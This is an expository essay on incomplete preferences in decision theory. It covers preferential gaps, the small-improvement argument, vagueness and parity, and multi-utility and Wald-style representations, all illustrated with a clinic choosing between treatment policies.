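# Incomplete preferences over decision policies, and what is lost by calling near-equal options equal

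## What does it mean for an agent to be unable to rank two policies?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its values and beliefs. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on the result, such as a person or a committee. The standard theory assumes that, between any two options, an agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it does neither.

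John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave utility theory its present form in the 1940s, granted that it might be more realistic to drop the assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two options or finds them equally good. Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that of all the theory's axioms this one is "perhaps the most questionable". Karni and Vierø (2022) quote both remarks in *Comparative Incompleteness* and add a medical case in which a patient has to choose between two treatments. Doctors expect one to add 20 years of life at 70 percent quality, and the other to add 15 years at 90 percent.

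Suppose now that a clinic's treatment committee must adopt a standing policy for every patient with the disease. Policy L always gives the longer-life treatment, and policy Q always gives the higher-quality treatment. A common way to compare them is to multiply years by quality, which gives 20 × 0.7 = 14 quality-adjusted years per patient for L and 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 for Q. A committee member who trusts this scale will find L slightly better. Another may reject the scale because she doubts that one multiplication can settle how twenty restricted years compare with fifteen years of nearly full health. She may study both policies for weeks and still neither prefer one to the other nor think them equally good.

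### Policies and rankings

A policy π, or plan, is a rule that assigns an action π(s) to every situation s in which the agent may face a choice. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length study of whether rational preferences must obey the standard axioms, uses a slightly less demanding definition, in which a plan specifies a choice only at the points the agent can reach while following it. Under this definition, L need not specify how to treat patients to whom the clinic has already given the other treatment, since there are none under L. The agent judges each policy as a whole, by the outcomes it would lead to and their probabilities.

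A preference relation records how the agent compares options two at a time. The usual starting point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* also adopts, is the relation "at least as good as", with the symbol ≽. The other relations follow from it:

- Strict preference: the agent finds L at least as good as Q, and does not find Q at least as good as L. In symbols, L ≻ Q means L ≽ Q and not Q ≽ L.
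- Indifference: the agent finds each at least as good as the other. L ∼ Q means L ≽ Q and Q ≽ L.
- Preferential gap: the agent finds neither at least as good as the other. L ∥ Q means not L ≽ Q and not Q ≽ L. Two options with a gap between them are unranked.

Completeness is the axiom that for every X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Transitivity is the axiom that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. The two are independent, so an agent's preferences can violate completeness and still satisfy transitivity.

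A preorder is a transitive relation on which every option is at least as good as itself. If it is also complete, it is an ordinary ranking with ties. If it is instead antisymmetric (X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X only when X and Y are the same option), it is a partial order, which has no ties between distinct options. The committee needs to allow both ties and unranked pairs, so a preorder suits it better than a partial order. Many writers call both structures "partial orderings".

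The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, an agent's preferences can be represented on a numerical scale, with higher numbers for preferred options, if and only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness is necessary because, of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so giving every option a number ranks every pair. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* likewise concludes that if neither of two items is better and they are not equally good, no assignment of one number to each can express how their values compare. A committee that scores L at 14 and Q at 13.5, and chooses by score, has therefore already assumed that the policies can be ranked.

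### One more month of life

Indifference and a gap both leave the doubtful member without a preference, and both are symmetrical. The usual way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly. In Gustafsson's terms, a sweetening of an option is the same option made certainly better in one respect the agent cares about, and a souring is the same option made certainly worse in one respect. Let L⁺ be L with one extra month of life at the same 70 percent quality. Every member prefers L⁺ to L. The test is whether the doubtful member now prefers L⁺ to Q.

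One colleague is indifferent between L and Q because he accepts the multiplication but puts quality of life under the longer treatment at 67.5 percent, which brings both policies to exactly 13.5. The extra month is worth about 0.056 of a quality-adjusted year to him, which is enough to put L⁺ ahead of Q. Neither the size of the bonus nor the scale matters, because anyone who has transitive preferences and is indifferent between two options must prefer an improved version of one to the other. From L⁺ ≽ L and L ≽ Q, transitivity gives L⁺ ≽ Q. If Q ≽ L⁺ also held, then L ≽ Q and Q ≽ L⁺ would give L ≽ L⁺, contradicting his preference for L⁺ over L. So L⁺ ≻ Q.

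The doubtful member had no preference between L and Q, and she reports that the month does not give her one between L⁺ and Q. So she has a preferential gap between L and Q, and was never indifferent between them.

The philosopher Ruth Chang named this reasoning the Small Improvement Argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version for preferences in the 1950s and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Philosophers still dispute whether reports like hers reveal real gaps or only vagueness and ignorance.

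The distinction between a negative and a positive sense of "equally good" explains the role of the extra month. The logician Sören Halldén drew it in a 1957 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) treats as the usual starting point of its field. In the negative sense, two options are equally good whenever neither is better. In the positive sense, any third option that is better than one must also be better than the other, and likewise for worse. L⁺ is better than L but, for the doubtful member, not better than Q, so L and Q are equal for her only in the negative sense. An analyst who uses only the negative sense will never find a gap, because that definition counts every gap as a tie.

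The same example shows that gaps, unlike ties, are not transitive. She has a gap between L⁺ and Q and another between Q and L, but she prefers L⁺ to L.

A gap survives some sweetenings but rarely all of them. If the longer treatment gave 40 years at 70 percent, she might well choose it without hesitation. Karni and Vierø measure incompleteness by the width of the gap. For a gamble, they take the smallest sure sum the person prefers to the gamble and subtract the largest sure sum she likes less than the gamble. The same method works for years of life. With L fixed and Q's quality held at 90 percent, she might prefer L whenever Q offers fewer than 13 years and prefer Q whenever it offers more than 18. Her gap would then be five years wide. For a member who trusts the multiplication, both thresholds are the same, about 15.6 years, so the width is zero.

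In a borderline case, the agent says she is not indifferent, but any improvement, however small, would decide the matter. Gustafsson stipulates that such an agent is indifferent, for a practical reason. If ties and gaps did not differ in how the agent responds to small changes, replacing every tie with a gap would not change anything she does, and completeness would lose its practical content. He does make a substantive assumption about symmetry, which is that if a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it should also remain under some slight worsening of the other.

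### Four situations that look alike

If the committee adopts L without conviction, an observer learns little about its preferences. If preference just means choice, as in the "revealed preference" approach popular among economists, completeness holds automatically, because the committee had to choose something. Danan points out in *Dissertation Abstract* that a choice straightforwardly reveals a preference only if we assume that preferences are complete.

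Several choices together can reveal more than one choice can. Suppose the doubtful member picks L over Q one day and Q over L⁺ another day, without changing her mind in between. If her preferences were complete and she never chose an option she liked less, these choices would show L ≽ Q and Q ≽ L⁺. Transitivity would then give L ≽ L⁺, but she prefers L⁺ to L. A complete and transitive ranking therefore cannot produce these choices, but an incomplete one easily can. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, likewise hold that an observer may be able to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness by choice behaviour, and they build a theory of choice on a weakened version of the standard consistency axiom.

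An agent that expresses no preference between two policies may be in any of four situations, two of which are exact equality and a gap in its preferences. In the table, Q⁺ is Q with one extra month at 90 percent quality.

| Situation | L against Q | L⁺ against Q | L against Q⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equality (13.5 each) | L ∼ Q | L⁺ ≻ Q | Q⁺ ≻ L |
| Near equality (14 and 13.5) | L ≻ Q | L⁺ ≻ Q | L ≻ Q⁺ |
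| Preferential gap | L ∥ Q | L⁺ ∥ Q | L ∥ Q⁺ |
| Comparison not yet made | no verdict yet | no verdict yet | no verdict yet |

Near equality is the easiest case to mistake for something else. Two options are nearly equal when their values on an agreed scale differ by less than a stated threshold, but one is still better. An observer who improves only Q and sees that a member does not switch to Q⁺ may wrongly conclude that the member cannot rank the two options, when the member preferred L all along. Under the multiplication, one month raises Q only to 13.575, and it would take seven months to raise it above L's value of 14.

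Near equality also requires a scale that measures how far apart the options are, while a ranking requires only their order. If only the order matters, the numbers 100 and 1 represent it as well as 14 and 13.5, and "half a unit apart" means nothing. Near equality, unlike indifference, also need not be transitive. If the threshold is three quarters of a quality-adjusted year, a third policy worth 13 is nearly equal to Q, and Q is nearly equal to L, but the third policy is a full year worse than L. A standard illustration uses a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain more sugar than the last, where nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups but anybody can taste the difference between the first and the last.

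The phrase "roughly equal" is ambiguous. Some writers use it to mean that two options differ only slightly in value. Others, following the philosophers James Griffin and Derek Parfit, use it when neither option is worse and slightly improving one does not make it better than the other. Rough equality in this second sense is a kind of gap in the agent's preferences.

Not having compared two policies yet, perhaps because nobody on the committee has read the trial data, is also different from being unable to rank them. The encyclopedia's survey of preferences calls this incompleteness uniquely resolvable, meaning that a complete ranking may lie behind it, which reflection or new information could uncover. Gustafsson goes further and treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. Just as a calculator can produce a sum it has not stored,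 a committee may already prefer L to Q before anyone has raised the question. On this view, the committee has a gap in its preferences only if its members would compare the policies and still arrive at no ranking. That is hard for the members to establish, because after deliberating without result they cannot always tell whether another month would have produced a ranking.

### Why a policy raises the stakes

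For a single patient, the four situations may not matter much, because she receives one treatment or the other and a doctor who hesitated can think again before the next case. But a policy applies the same answer to every patient.

If two treatments are exactly equal, the committee could toss a coin for each of ten thousand patients and lose nothing. If they are only nearly equal, a small loss recurs each time the clinic gives the worse one. If quality-adjusted years add up across patients, losing half a year each comes to 500 years over a thousand patients. With a gap in the ranking, there is no agreed total to compute, but a series of choices can still leave patients worse off. Suppose the clinic starts with L⁺ and moves to Q. The doubtful member does not oppose this, since she does not prefer L⁺ to Q. Later the clinic moves from Q to L, and again she has no objection. Every later patient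 now gets one month less than under the original policy, although neither move went against her preferences. A member who was indifferent between L and Q would have stopped the first move, because he prefers L⁺ to Q.

Warren Quinn's self-torturer is a more extreme example of how a rule can be much worse than any of the acts it prescribes. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he may stay put or advance one setting, for which he receives $10,000, and he may never go back. No setting hurts noticeably more than the one before it. If he advances every week, he ends with ten million dollars and pain so severe that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0. Each step looks like a good bargain on its own, but the policy of always advancing looks terrible when he compares it with never starting.

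Choosing among policies also creates many more comparisons that nobody has made. If the committee may assign either treatment to each of ten patient groups, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies and more than half a million pairs to compare. Patients will arrive long before it has compared them all. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, uses the term "decisional inescapability" for the fact that a choice may have to be made whether or not the judgement behind it is finished. But the committee does not need a complete ranking to act well if it can establish that one policy is better than all the others.

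## Why might a reasonable agent leave two options unranked?

After weeks of study, the clinic's doubtful member still has not ranked L, the longer-life policy, against Q, the higher-quality one. If rationality requires completeness, she has made a mistake, and her colleagues can fairly ask her to keep deliberating until she ranks them. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, thought that it does not. He granted that other axioms of utility theory also describe real people badly, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as an ideal.

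Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that an agent can rank any two lotteries, which are gambles with stated probabilities. Two prizes are enough to make infinitely many lotteries, one for each probability between 0 and 1. Some comparisons between lotteries concern situations the agent will never face, and Aumann thought she might feel unable to give an honest answer about them. Others are too complex for her to have any insight into. Aumann developed a parallel utility theory without the completeness axiom, so dropping completeness does not require giving up utility theory.

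Part of the objection to completeness is that a finite agent can't compare every pair of options. Defenders of the axiom have a good reply if they adopt the dispositional view of preference in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*. On that view, completeness requires only that the agent would rank the options in any pair she did compare, or judge them tied.

That works for lotteries nobody has looked at, but less well for those too complex to grasp, because it is unclear what the agent would conclude about them. It does not help with the doubtful member, because she has already made the comparison. Showing that completeness is not a norm requires a case like hers and some reason to think she has made no mistake.

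### The small-improvement argument

Recall that L⁺ is L with one extra month of life. The argument against completeness then goes as follows:

1. The member does not prefer L to Q, and does not prefer Q to L.
2. She prefers L⁺ to L.
3. She does not prefer L⁺ to Q.
4. If she prefers L⁺ to L and is indifferent between L and Q, then she prefers L⁺ to Q. **(This step uses transitivity.)**
5. So she is not indifferent between L and Q (from 2, 3 and 4).
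6. So she neither prefers one of them nor is indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete (from 1 and 5).

Premises 1 to 3 are her own reports. To conclude that *rational* preferences can be incomplete, we must also assume that a rational person could give those reports. Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* quotes a 1974 version by the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, about a woman who has no preference between her virtue and either $1,000 or $1,500, though she clearly prefers $1,500 to $1,000.

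The argument also works for value if "prefers" is replaced with "is better than". The conclusion is then that neither policy is better than the other and they are not equally good. Most of the dispute is about this version, because if one policy is better, a member who wants the better policy still has something to find out.

Raleigh objects that the argument can be reversed. If we keep the three reports but assume completeness instead of transitivity, the member must be indifferent between L and Q, since she prefers neither. But she prefers L⁺ to L and does not prefer L⁺ to Q, so her preferences violate transitivity. The reports, completeness and transitivity cannot all be right, and the argument gives no reason to reject one rather than another. Some versions replace premise 4 with a rule that equally good options are interchangeable in any comparison, but Raleigh shows that this rule already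 entails the transitivity step.

Transitivity also has critics, and several of their counterexamples are series of small steps like the self-torturer's. The usual money-pump arguments for transitivity can't settle which axiom to give up because, as Raleigh notes, they assume completeness. He leans weakly towards keeping transitivity, and there is a practical reason to agree with him. If we keep completeness instead, we have to say that the member is indifferent between L and Q, and between Q and L⁺, while preferring L⁺ to L. Improving L to L⁺ would then leave her indifferent between it and Q, just as it would leave the two unranked if her preferences were incomplete. She also couldn't score the policies on a single scale, which requires both completeness and transitivity. The committee would therefore gain little by insisting on completeness.

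The remaining way out is to reject her reports.

### Perhaps she just doesn't know

The legal scholar Donald Regan holds that a fully rational person would never make the three judgements together, and should conclude only that she is uncertain how the options compare. On his view, either one policy is better or the two are exactly equal, and the member does not yet know which.

If Regan is right, there is a fact she hasn't found yet, and she might find it with more thought. Until then, she can treat the question like any other uncertainty. Suppose she believes the correct figure for quality of life under the longer treatment is between 65 and 70 percent, with every figure in that range equally likely. L is then worth between 13 and 14 quality-adjusted years, or 13.5 on average, which is what Q is worth. The extra month in L⁺ raises its average above 13.5. If she goes by averages, she should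 prefer L⁺ to Q, and her third report was a mistake.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives the example of tasting a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea, and judging that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to attribute these judgments to ignorance, because you have both drinks in front of you and you are the authority on what tastes better to you.

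Someone who believes in hidden answers could accept this for drinks and still deny it for careers or medical policies, where nobody has that kind of authority. Chang's example for such cases is an appointments committee comparing two philosophers, Aye and Bea. After reading all their work and taking advice from around the world, the members conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks their research gives them positive evidence for this conclusion, and doesn't merely leave them without evidence that one is more talented. The members could all be wrong, but if careful people often reach such verdicts, anyone who calls them mistaken needs to explain why the same mistake keeps happening.

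Chang also has a version that does not depend on anyone's judgment about a particular pair. Applied to the clinic, it varies the length of life under L. At 5 years L is clearly worse than Q, and at 40 years it is clearly better. Suppose that adding a single day can never take L from worse than Q to better. Then at some length in between, L is neither better nor worse. If it were exactly as good as Q there, half a day more would make it better and half a day less would make it worse. Those two versions are only one day apart, which contradicts the assumption. So at that length L is not better, worse or equally good.

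This should raise suspicion because it resembles the sorites, an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so if we keep removing grains, even the last one counts as a heap. The usual explanation is that "heap" is vague.

### Perhaps "better than" is vague

In Andersson and Herlitz's 2022 collection *Value Incommensurability*, John Broome argues that vagueness explains all such cases. He thinks "better than" works in the same way as "redder than". Suppose a reddish orange is compared with a series of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The reds at one end are definitely redder than the orange and the purples at the other end are definitely not, but somewhere in the middle there is no clear answer.

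He relies on supervaluationism, a theory on which a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, called sharpenings. A sentence is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. Suppose the sharpenings of "better policy" put quality of life under L anywhere from 65 to 70 percent. L is better than Q above 67.5 percent, worse below it, and equal at 67.5. Each sharpening gives a complete ranking, but none of these three claims is definitely true. The extra month lowers the point of equality only to about 67.2 percent, which is still within the range, so it is also unclear whether L⁺ is better than Q, although L⁺ is better than L on every sharpening.

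This reproduces the member's reports almost exactly, except that "L is not better than Q" becomes "L is not *definitely* better than Q". Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, concludes that the argument fails to establish strict incomparability because it does not rule out this sort of indeterminacy. Preferences allow the same two readings. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* considers someone who will not rank a career as a clarinettist against one in law. We might take her preferences to be either incomplete or indeterminate, and the paper argues that the choice affects whether the money-pump argument for transitivity succeeds.

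On Broome's view, more thought might show the chooser that some sharpenings were never acceptable, for instance that 65 percent is too low. But once she has the right range, there is nothing more to discover about which policy is better.

#### The collapsing principle

Broome also wants to show that there are no gaps of any other kind. He calls a gap "hard" if neither option is definitely better and the two are definitely not equally good, and "soft" if the matter is only vague. In the 1990s he proposed a collapsing principle to rule out hard gaps. Under this principle, if it is definitely false that Q is better than L, but not definitely false that L is better than Q, then L is definitely better than Q.

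Suppose we lengthen the lives under L again. There is a hard gap at 22 years, L is definitely better at 40, and the border between the two is vague around 30. At 30 years, Q is definitely not better than L, and it is unclear whether L is better than Q. The principle then implies that L is definitely better, contradicting the assumption that this is unclear. So if the principle is true, a hard gap cannot have a vague border, and since the border of "better than" surely is vague, there are no hard gaps.

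The philosopher Luke Elson has convinced Broome that the principle has exceptions, using an example about holidays. Elson prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and size makes no other difference to him. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is borderline. Since France might be the better destination and Ireland definitely is not, the principle implies that France is definitely better. But if France does not count as large, it is exactly as good as Ireland.

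Erik Carlson and Johan Gustafsson have also given counterexamples. In Gustafsson's, two cavaliers are alike except that one is definitely not bald and the other is borderline bald. If baldness is the only flaw that counts, the first is certainly no worse than the second, but he is better only if the second is bald.

Broome replies that such cases are contrived and that the principle may well hold for ordinary ones. His reply is plausible for the clinic, because every extra year under L makes L better, whereas in the counterexamples all the value depends on which side of a line something falls. But a principle with known exceptions cannot prove that hard gaps are impossible, and Broome now treats it as only some evidence.

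Broome also notes that as lives under L get longer, L seems to come steadily closer to being better than Q. Vagueness explains this, because more and more sharpenings favour L. Within a hard gap, every version of L would stand in the same relation to Q. Broome admits that this argument is inconclusive too, since a defender of hard gaps could explain the gradual change in some other way.

#### Would a coin settle it?

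Chang's main objection to the vagueness view, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, is that we can settle a borderline case by stipulation, but not a hard comparison. Suppose Jack must sort people into "bald" and "not bald", and Herbert is a borderline case. Jack can flip a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they do not really disagree. But if Jack says Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill says he was not, they do disagree, and a coin would not help. Chang calls this "resolutional remainder", meaning that the question stays open after someone has stipulated an answer.

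This seems true of the clinic. Two members who favour 66 and 69 percent disagree about what matters to patients, and they would not accept that they are just using "better" differently. Chang allows that there might be a kind of vagueness whose borderline cases always stay open to argument, but says that its defenders have not yet explained it. So if hard comparisons are vague, they are probably not vague in quite the same way as "bald".

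The two views also give different advice. The clinic could move from L⁺ to Q, and later from Q to L, leaving patients a month worse off. On every sharpening, either L⁺ is better than Q or Q is better than L, so Broome's reasoning makes it definite that one of the moves was wrong, although there may be no answer as to which. Chang thinks that hard cases permit such a sequence, and that part of their significance is that a rational agent may change direction even at some loss.

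#### A sharp line that nobody can find

One can agree with Broome that "better than" is vague and still believe that the options have a definite ranking. Epistemicists, the best known of whom is Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries which we cannot locate. On this view, a man who is losing his hair becomes bald at an exact point, but we will never know what it is. Applied to the clinic, the view implies that exactly one of "L is better", "Q is better" and "they are equally good" is true. Unlike Regan's uncertain chooser, the member has no hope of finding out which, however long she thinks.

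Epistemicists can argue that their view rules out real gaps. Suppose that "good policy" has a sharp boundary, with L just inside it and Q just outside. A good policy is presumably better than one that is not good, so L is better than Q, even though the two are so different and so close in value that nobody could tell. The argument depends on this boundary, which many people find incredible. But if there is a range of lengths at which L and Q are unranked, it must begin somewhere, and a theory that gives it an exact starting point also has a sharp boundary.

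In practice, the member could treat this like ordinary ignorance and ask how likely each figure is to be correct. But she could not justify another meeting by saying that it might reveal the answer.

### Perhaps they are on a par

Chang thinks the member has correctly understood that neither policy is better and that they are not equally good. Philosophers such as Joseph Raz would infer that the two are incomparable. Chang replies that this follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. She proposes a fourth, which she calls being "on a par".

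Chang's chaining argument is meant to show that this fourth relation exists. She assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. She then imagines a terrible sculptor, Talentlessi, who is certainly comparable with Mozart because he is much worse. A series of slight improvements, each in one respect, makes Talentlessi as good as Michelangelo. Her key premise is that one such improvement cannot make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. So every sculptor in the chain is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, some other relation must.

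Chang restricts the premise to cases where we can balance the relevant considerations against each other. Without that restriction, it can fail. Suppose we refuse to weigh one person's well-being against another's, and call a situation better only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Then a situation where you have 10 and I have 9 is incomparable with one where you have 9 and I have 10. Raising your 9 to 10 makes the second situation better, so here one small change makes the two comparable. A clinic member who distrusts the multiplication might doubt that the considerations in the clinic's choice can be balanced in the way Chang requires.

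Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument is probably a sorites, like the argument that nobody with a million pounds is rich because one more pound never makes a person rich. If "comparable with Mozart" has a vague boundary, the key premise sounds plausible for the same bad reason as the claim about the pound. If the boundary is sharp, some small change does make the difference and the premise is false. To use the premise, Chang would first have to show that there is no boundary at all, and then she would not need the chain.

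Chang answers that "comparable" can be vague only if one of the relations that make up comparability is vague. But Elson's proposal meets that condition, because if some sculptors are on a vague border between being worse than Mozart and being incomparable with him, then "worse than Mozart" is vague. Elson's criticism of the argument therefore seems to stand. It shows only that the chain gives no independent reason to believe in parity, and Elson accepts that this does not show parity is false.

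If L and Q are either on a par or incomparable, the committee has nothing left to find out about how they compare, and its members can stop looking for a winner without having failed. Chang thinks the difference between parity and incomparability matters because a choice can be justified only if the options can be compared, so parity would still allow the committee to justify its choice. In preference notation, however, both cases are written L ∥ Q.

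### Conflicting values and imprecise beliefs

So far the committee has known what each treatment does but has had difficulty weighing length of life against quality. Raz describes a more deliberate kind of gap in values. Someone may refuse to compare time with a spouse to a sum of money, however much she learns about the money, because part of having such a relationship is not regarding it as exchangeable.

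A gap can also come from beliefs. The introduction to Andersson and Herlitz's collection traces the idea to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 discussed probabilities that cannot be compared. Suppose the 20 years under L are an average. Patients who respond to the treatment live for 25 years and the others for 10, and one small trial put the response rate at two thirds. A colleague fully trusts the multiplication, but she thinks the evidence supports any response rate from 50 to 75 percent and sees no basis for choosing one. For her, L is worth between 12.25 and about 14.9 quality-adjusted years, while Q is worth 13.5. If she prefers a policy only when it is worth more at every rate in her range, she has a gap that an extra month does not close.

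The sweetening test therefore cannot distinguish the colleague from the doubtful member, but a larger trial can. If the trial showed that the response rate was above 62 percent, the colleague would prefer L, while the doubtful member would be no closer to a ranking. The committee can find out which problem it has before the trial by asking both of them what they would choose if the rate were known to be exactly 60 percent, and then if it were exactly 70. The colleague will pick Q at 60 percent and L at 70, but the doubtful member may well have no preference in either case.

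## How is a partial ranking of policies written down, and which policies does it permit?

The doubtful member cannot settle how much a restricted year of life is worth, and her colleague cannot settle how many patients will respond to the longer treatment. The committee can represent both unsettled questions by giving each policy a set of scores instead of one, and ranking two policies only when every score puts them in the same order.

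Suppose the doubtful member accepts any figure from 65 to 70 percent for quality of life under L, and sees no basis for averaging them. Each figure gives a function u that assigns a score to every policy. If U is the set of these functions, her preferences are as follows:

X ≽ Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in U.

L scores between 13 and 14 over this range and Q scores 13.5, so the two are unranked. L⁺ scores between 13.05 and 14.06, so it is also unranked against Q, but it beats L at every value in the range. The set of scores therefore matches the reports that the small-improvement argument starts from.

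Under this definition, she strictly prefers X to Y when X scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. She is indifferent only if X and Y score the same on all of them. Her preferences are transitive because "at least as high" is transitive for each function. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, call such a set of functions a multi-representation, and note that von Neumann and Morgenstern had envisaged the idea but did not develop it.

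A group can use the same notation. If each committee member fully trusts one figure, U is the list of the members' scales, and the committee finds L at least as good as Q only when no member scores L lower than Q.

### Which preferences have this form?

A set of scales might look like just one convenient model of a gap. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that it covers every agent who satisfies the other standard axioms. Their theorem is about lotteries, and a policy whose outcomes have known probabilities is a lottery. Besides transitivity, it needs two axioms:

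- Independence: for any lotteries p, q and r, and any α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.
- Continuity: if p₁ ≽ q₁, p₂ ≽ q₂ and so on, and the two sequences converge to p and q, then p ≽ q.

If a committee prefers L to Q, independence requires it also to prefer a coin toss between L and any third policy to the same toss with Q in place of L. McCarthy and colleagues point out that few people's tastes in mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar would satisfy this axiom. The axiom is more plausible for lotteries, because the agent ends up with only one of the things in the mixture.

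The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that p ≽ q exactly when, for every u in U, the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q. If the preferences are also complete, U shrinks to essentially one function, and the theorem reduces to the ordinary expected utility theorem.

With finitely many outcomes, the proof is geometric. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) gives a version that also allows for uncertain states of the world. Each lottery is a list of probabilities, one per outcome. By independence, whether p ≽ q depends only on the difference p − q, so the agent's preferences can be described by the set of probability shifts between outcomes that she approves. If she approves two shifts, she approves any combination of them with nonnegative weights, so the set is a wedge with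 its tip at zero. By continuity, the wedge includes its edges. Any such wedge is the overlap of half-spaces, each consisting of everything on one side of a flat surface through zero. Each half-space contains exactly the shifts that do not lower the expected value of one utility function, so the agent approves a shift exactly when it does not lower the expected value of any function in the set. If her preferences are complete, the wedge is a whole half-space, and one function is enough to describe it.

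*Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) states that the set of utility functions is, in effect, unique up to rescaling the functions, adding constants to them, and adding weighted averages of functions already in the set. None of these changes alters the ranking. An average can't create a new disagreement, because if every function in the set gives p the higher value, so does any average of them. The averages will matter below, because one of the choice rules is sensitive to them.

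Leonetti also found that, when each lottery has finitely many possible prizes, the theorem holds if the full set of prizes can be listed one after another, even in an endless list. It fails for some preferences when there are too many prizes to list, as with every possible length of life measured to infinitely many decimal places. Dubra and colleagues' result covers many such cases because they assume a stronger form of continuity. The limit doesn't affect a clinic that measures life in whole months, because those can be listed.

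Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, extend the theorem further by keeping independence and dropping any combination of completeness, transitivity and continuity. In the most general case, a family of sets, called coalitions, replaces the single set of utility functions, and p is at least as good as q when every coalition contains at least one function that scores p at least as high as q.

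### Sets of probabilities, and sets of both

The colleague who is waiting for a larger trial has one utility function and many probabilities. Truman Bewley gave the standard account of such preferences in a paper circulated in 1986 and published in 2002. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) states his rule formally. Given a utility function u and a set P of probability distributions over the states of the world, X ≽ Y if and only if X's expected utility is at least Y's under every distribution in P.

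For the colleague, P contains every response rate from 50 to 75 percent. L and Q are unranked because L is better at some of these rates and Q at others.

Nakamura and Yanagita contrast this with a rule on which one policy counts as at least as good as another if *some* distribution in the set ranks it so. Preferences under that rule are complete, because any single distribution ranks one policy at least as high as the other, but they are not transitive. The colleague would count L as at least as good as Q (at 75 percent) and Q as at least as good as L⁺ (at 50 percent), but L is not at least as good as L⁺ at any percentage. So when an agent's distributions disagree in this way, the agent will violate completeness if it requires all of them to agree, or transitivity if it requires only one.

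When both values and beliefs are unsettled, it matters how the agent combines them. Suppose the committee has two advisers. One expects half the patients to respond and puts quality of life under L at 80 percent, so for her L is worth 14 quality-adjusted years. The other expects three quarters to respond but puts quality at 65 percent, which gives about 13.8. Both prefer L to Q, which is worth 13.5. But if the committee collects the response rates in one set and the quality figures in another, and tries every combination, one combination will be a response rate of 50 percent with a quality of 65 percent. L is then worth less than 11.4, so the committee can no longer rank L above Q, even though both advisers do. Nau observes that separate sets arise naturally when people assess probabilities and utilities independently, but that they lack a compelling axiomatic basis. He favours keeping each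 probability paired with its utility.

Sets of probability-utility pairs are harder to handle mathematically, because the average of two pairs is usually not a pair. Suppose one adviser assigns probability 0.8 to a state and utility 0.8 to a prize, while another assigns 0.2 to each. If we average their valuations, the prize is worth 0.68 in that state and 0.32 outside it, as though its value depended on the state. Nau's main result is that a stronger axiom about preferences in different states yields a representation by probability-utility pairs alone.

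### Wald's decision rules

Statisticians worked with the same structure before economists dropped completeness. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, studied rules that specify an action for every possible observation. Each rule δ has a risk R(θ, δ), its expected loss if θ is the true state of the world. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one, and Wald discarded dominated rules.

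Suppose that either L or Q is the right treatment for everyone, that a patient given the wrong one loses one quality-adjusted year, and that a small trial identifies the right one 80 percent of the time.

| Rule | Risk if L is right | Risk if Q is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always give L | 0 | 1 |
| Always give Q | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the trial | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do the opposite of the trial | 0.8 | 0.8 |

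Following the trial dominates doing the opposite. The other three rules are unranked, since each either does best of the three in one state or does moderately well in both.

A Bayesian would instead start with a probability π that L is right and minimise expected risk. Always giving L has an expected risk of 1 − π, always giving Q has π, and following the trial has 0.2 whatever π is. So following the trial is best when π is between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range, she does better to ignore the trial and always give whichever option she already thinks is more likely to be right. Each of the three surviving rules is therefore best for some π. Wald's complete class theorem generalises this. With finitely many states, and under mild technical conditions, every undominated rule minimises expected risk for some prior probability, if the agent may also randomise between rules. Conversely, any rule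 that is best for a prior giving every state a positive probability is undominated.

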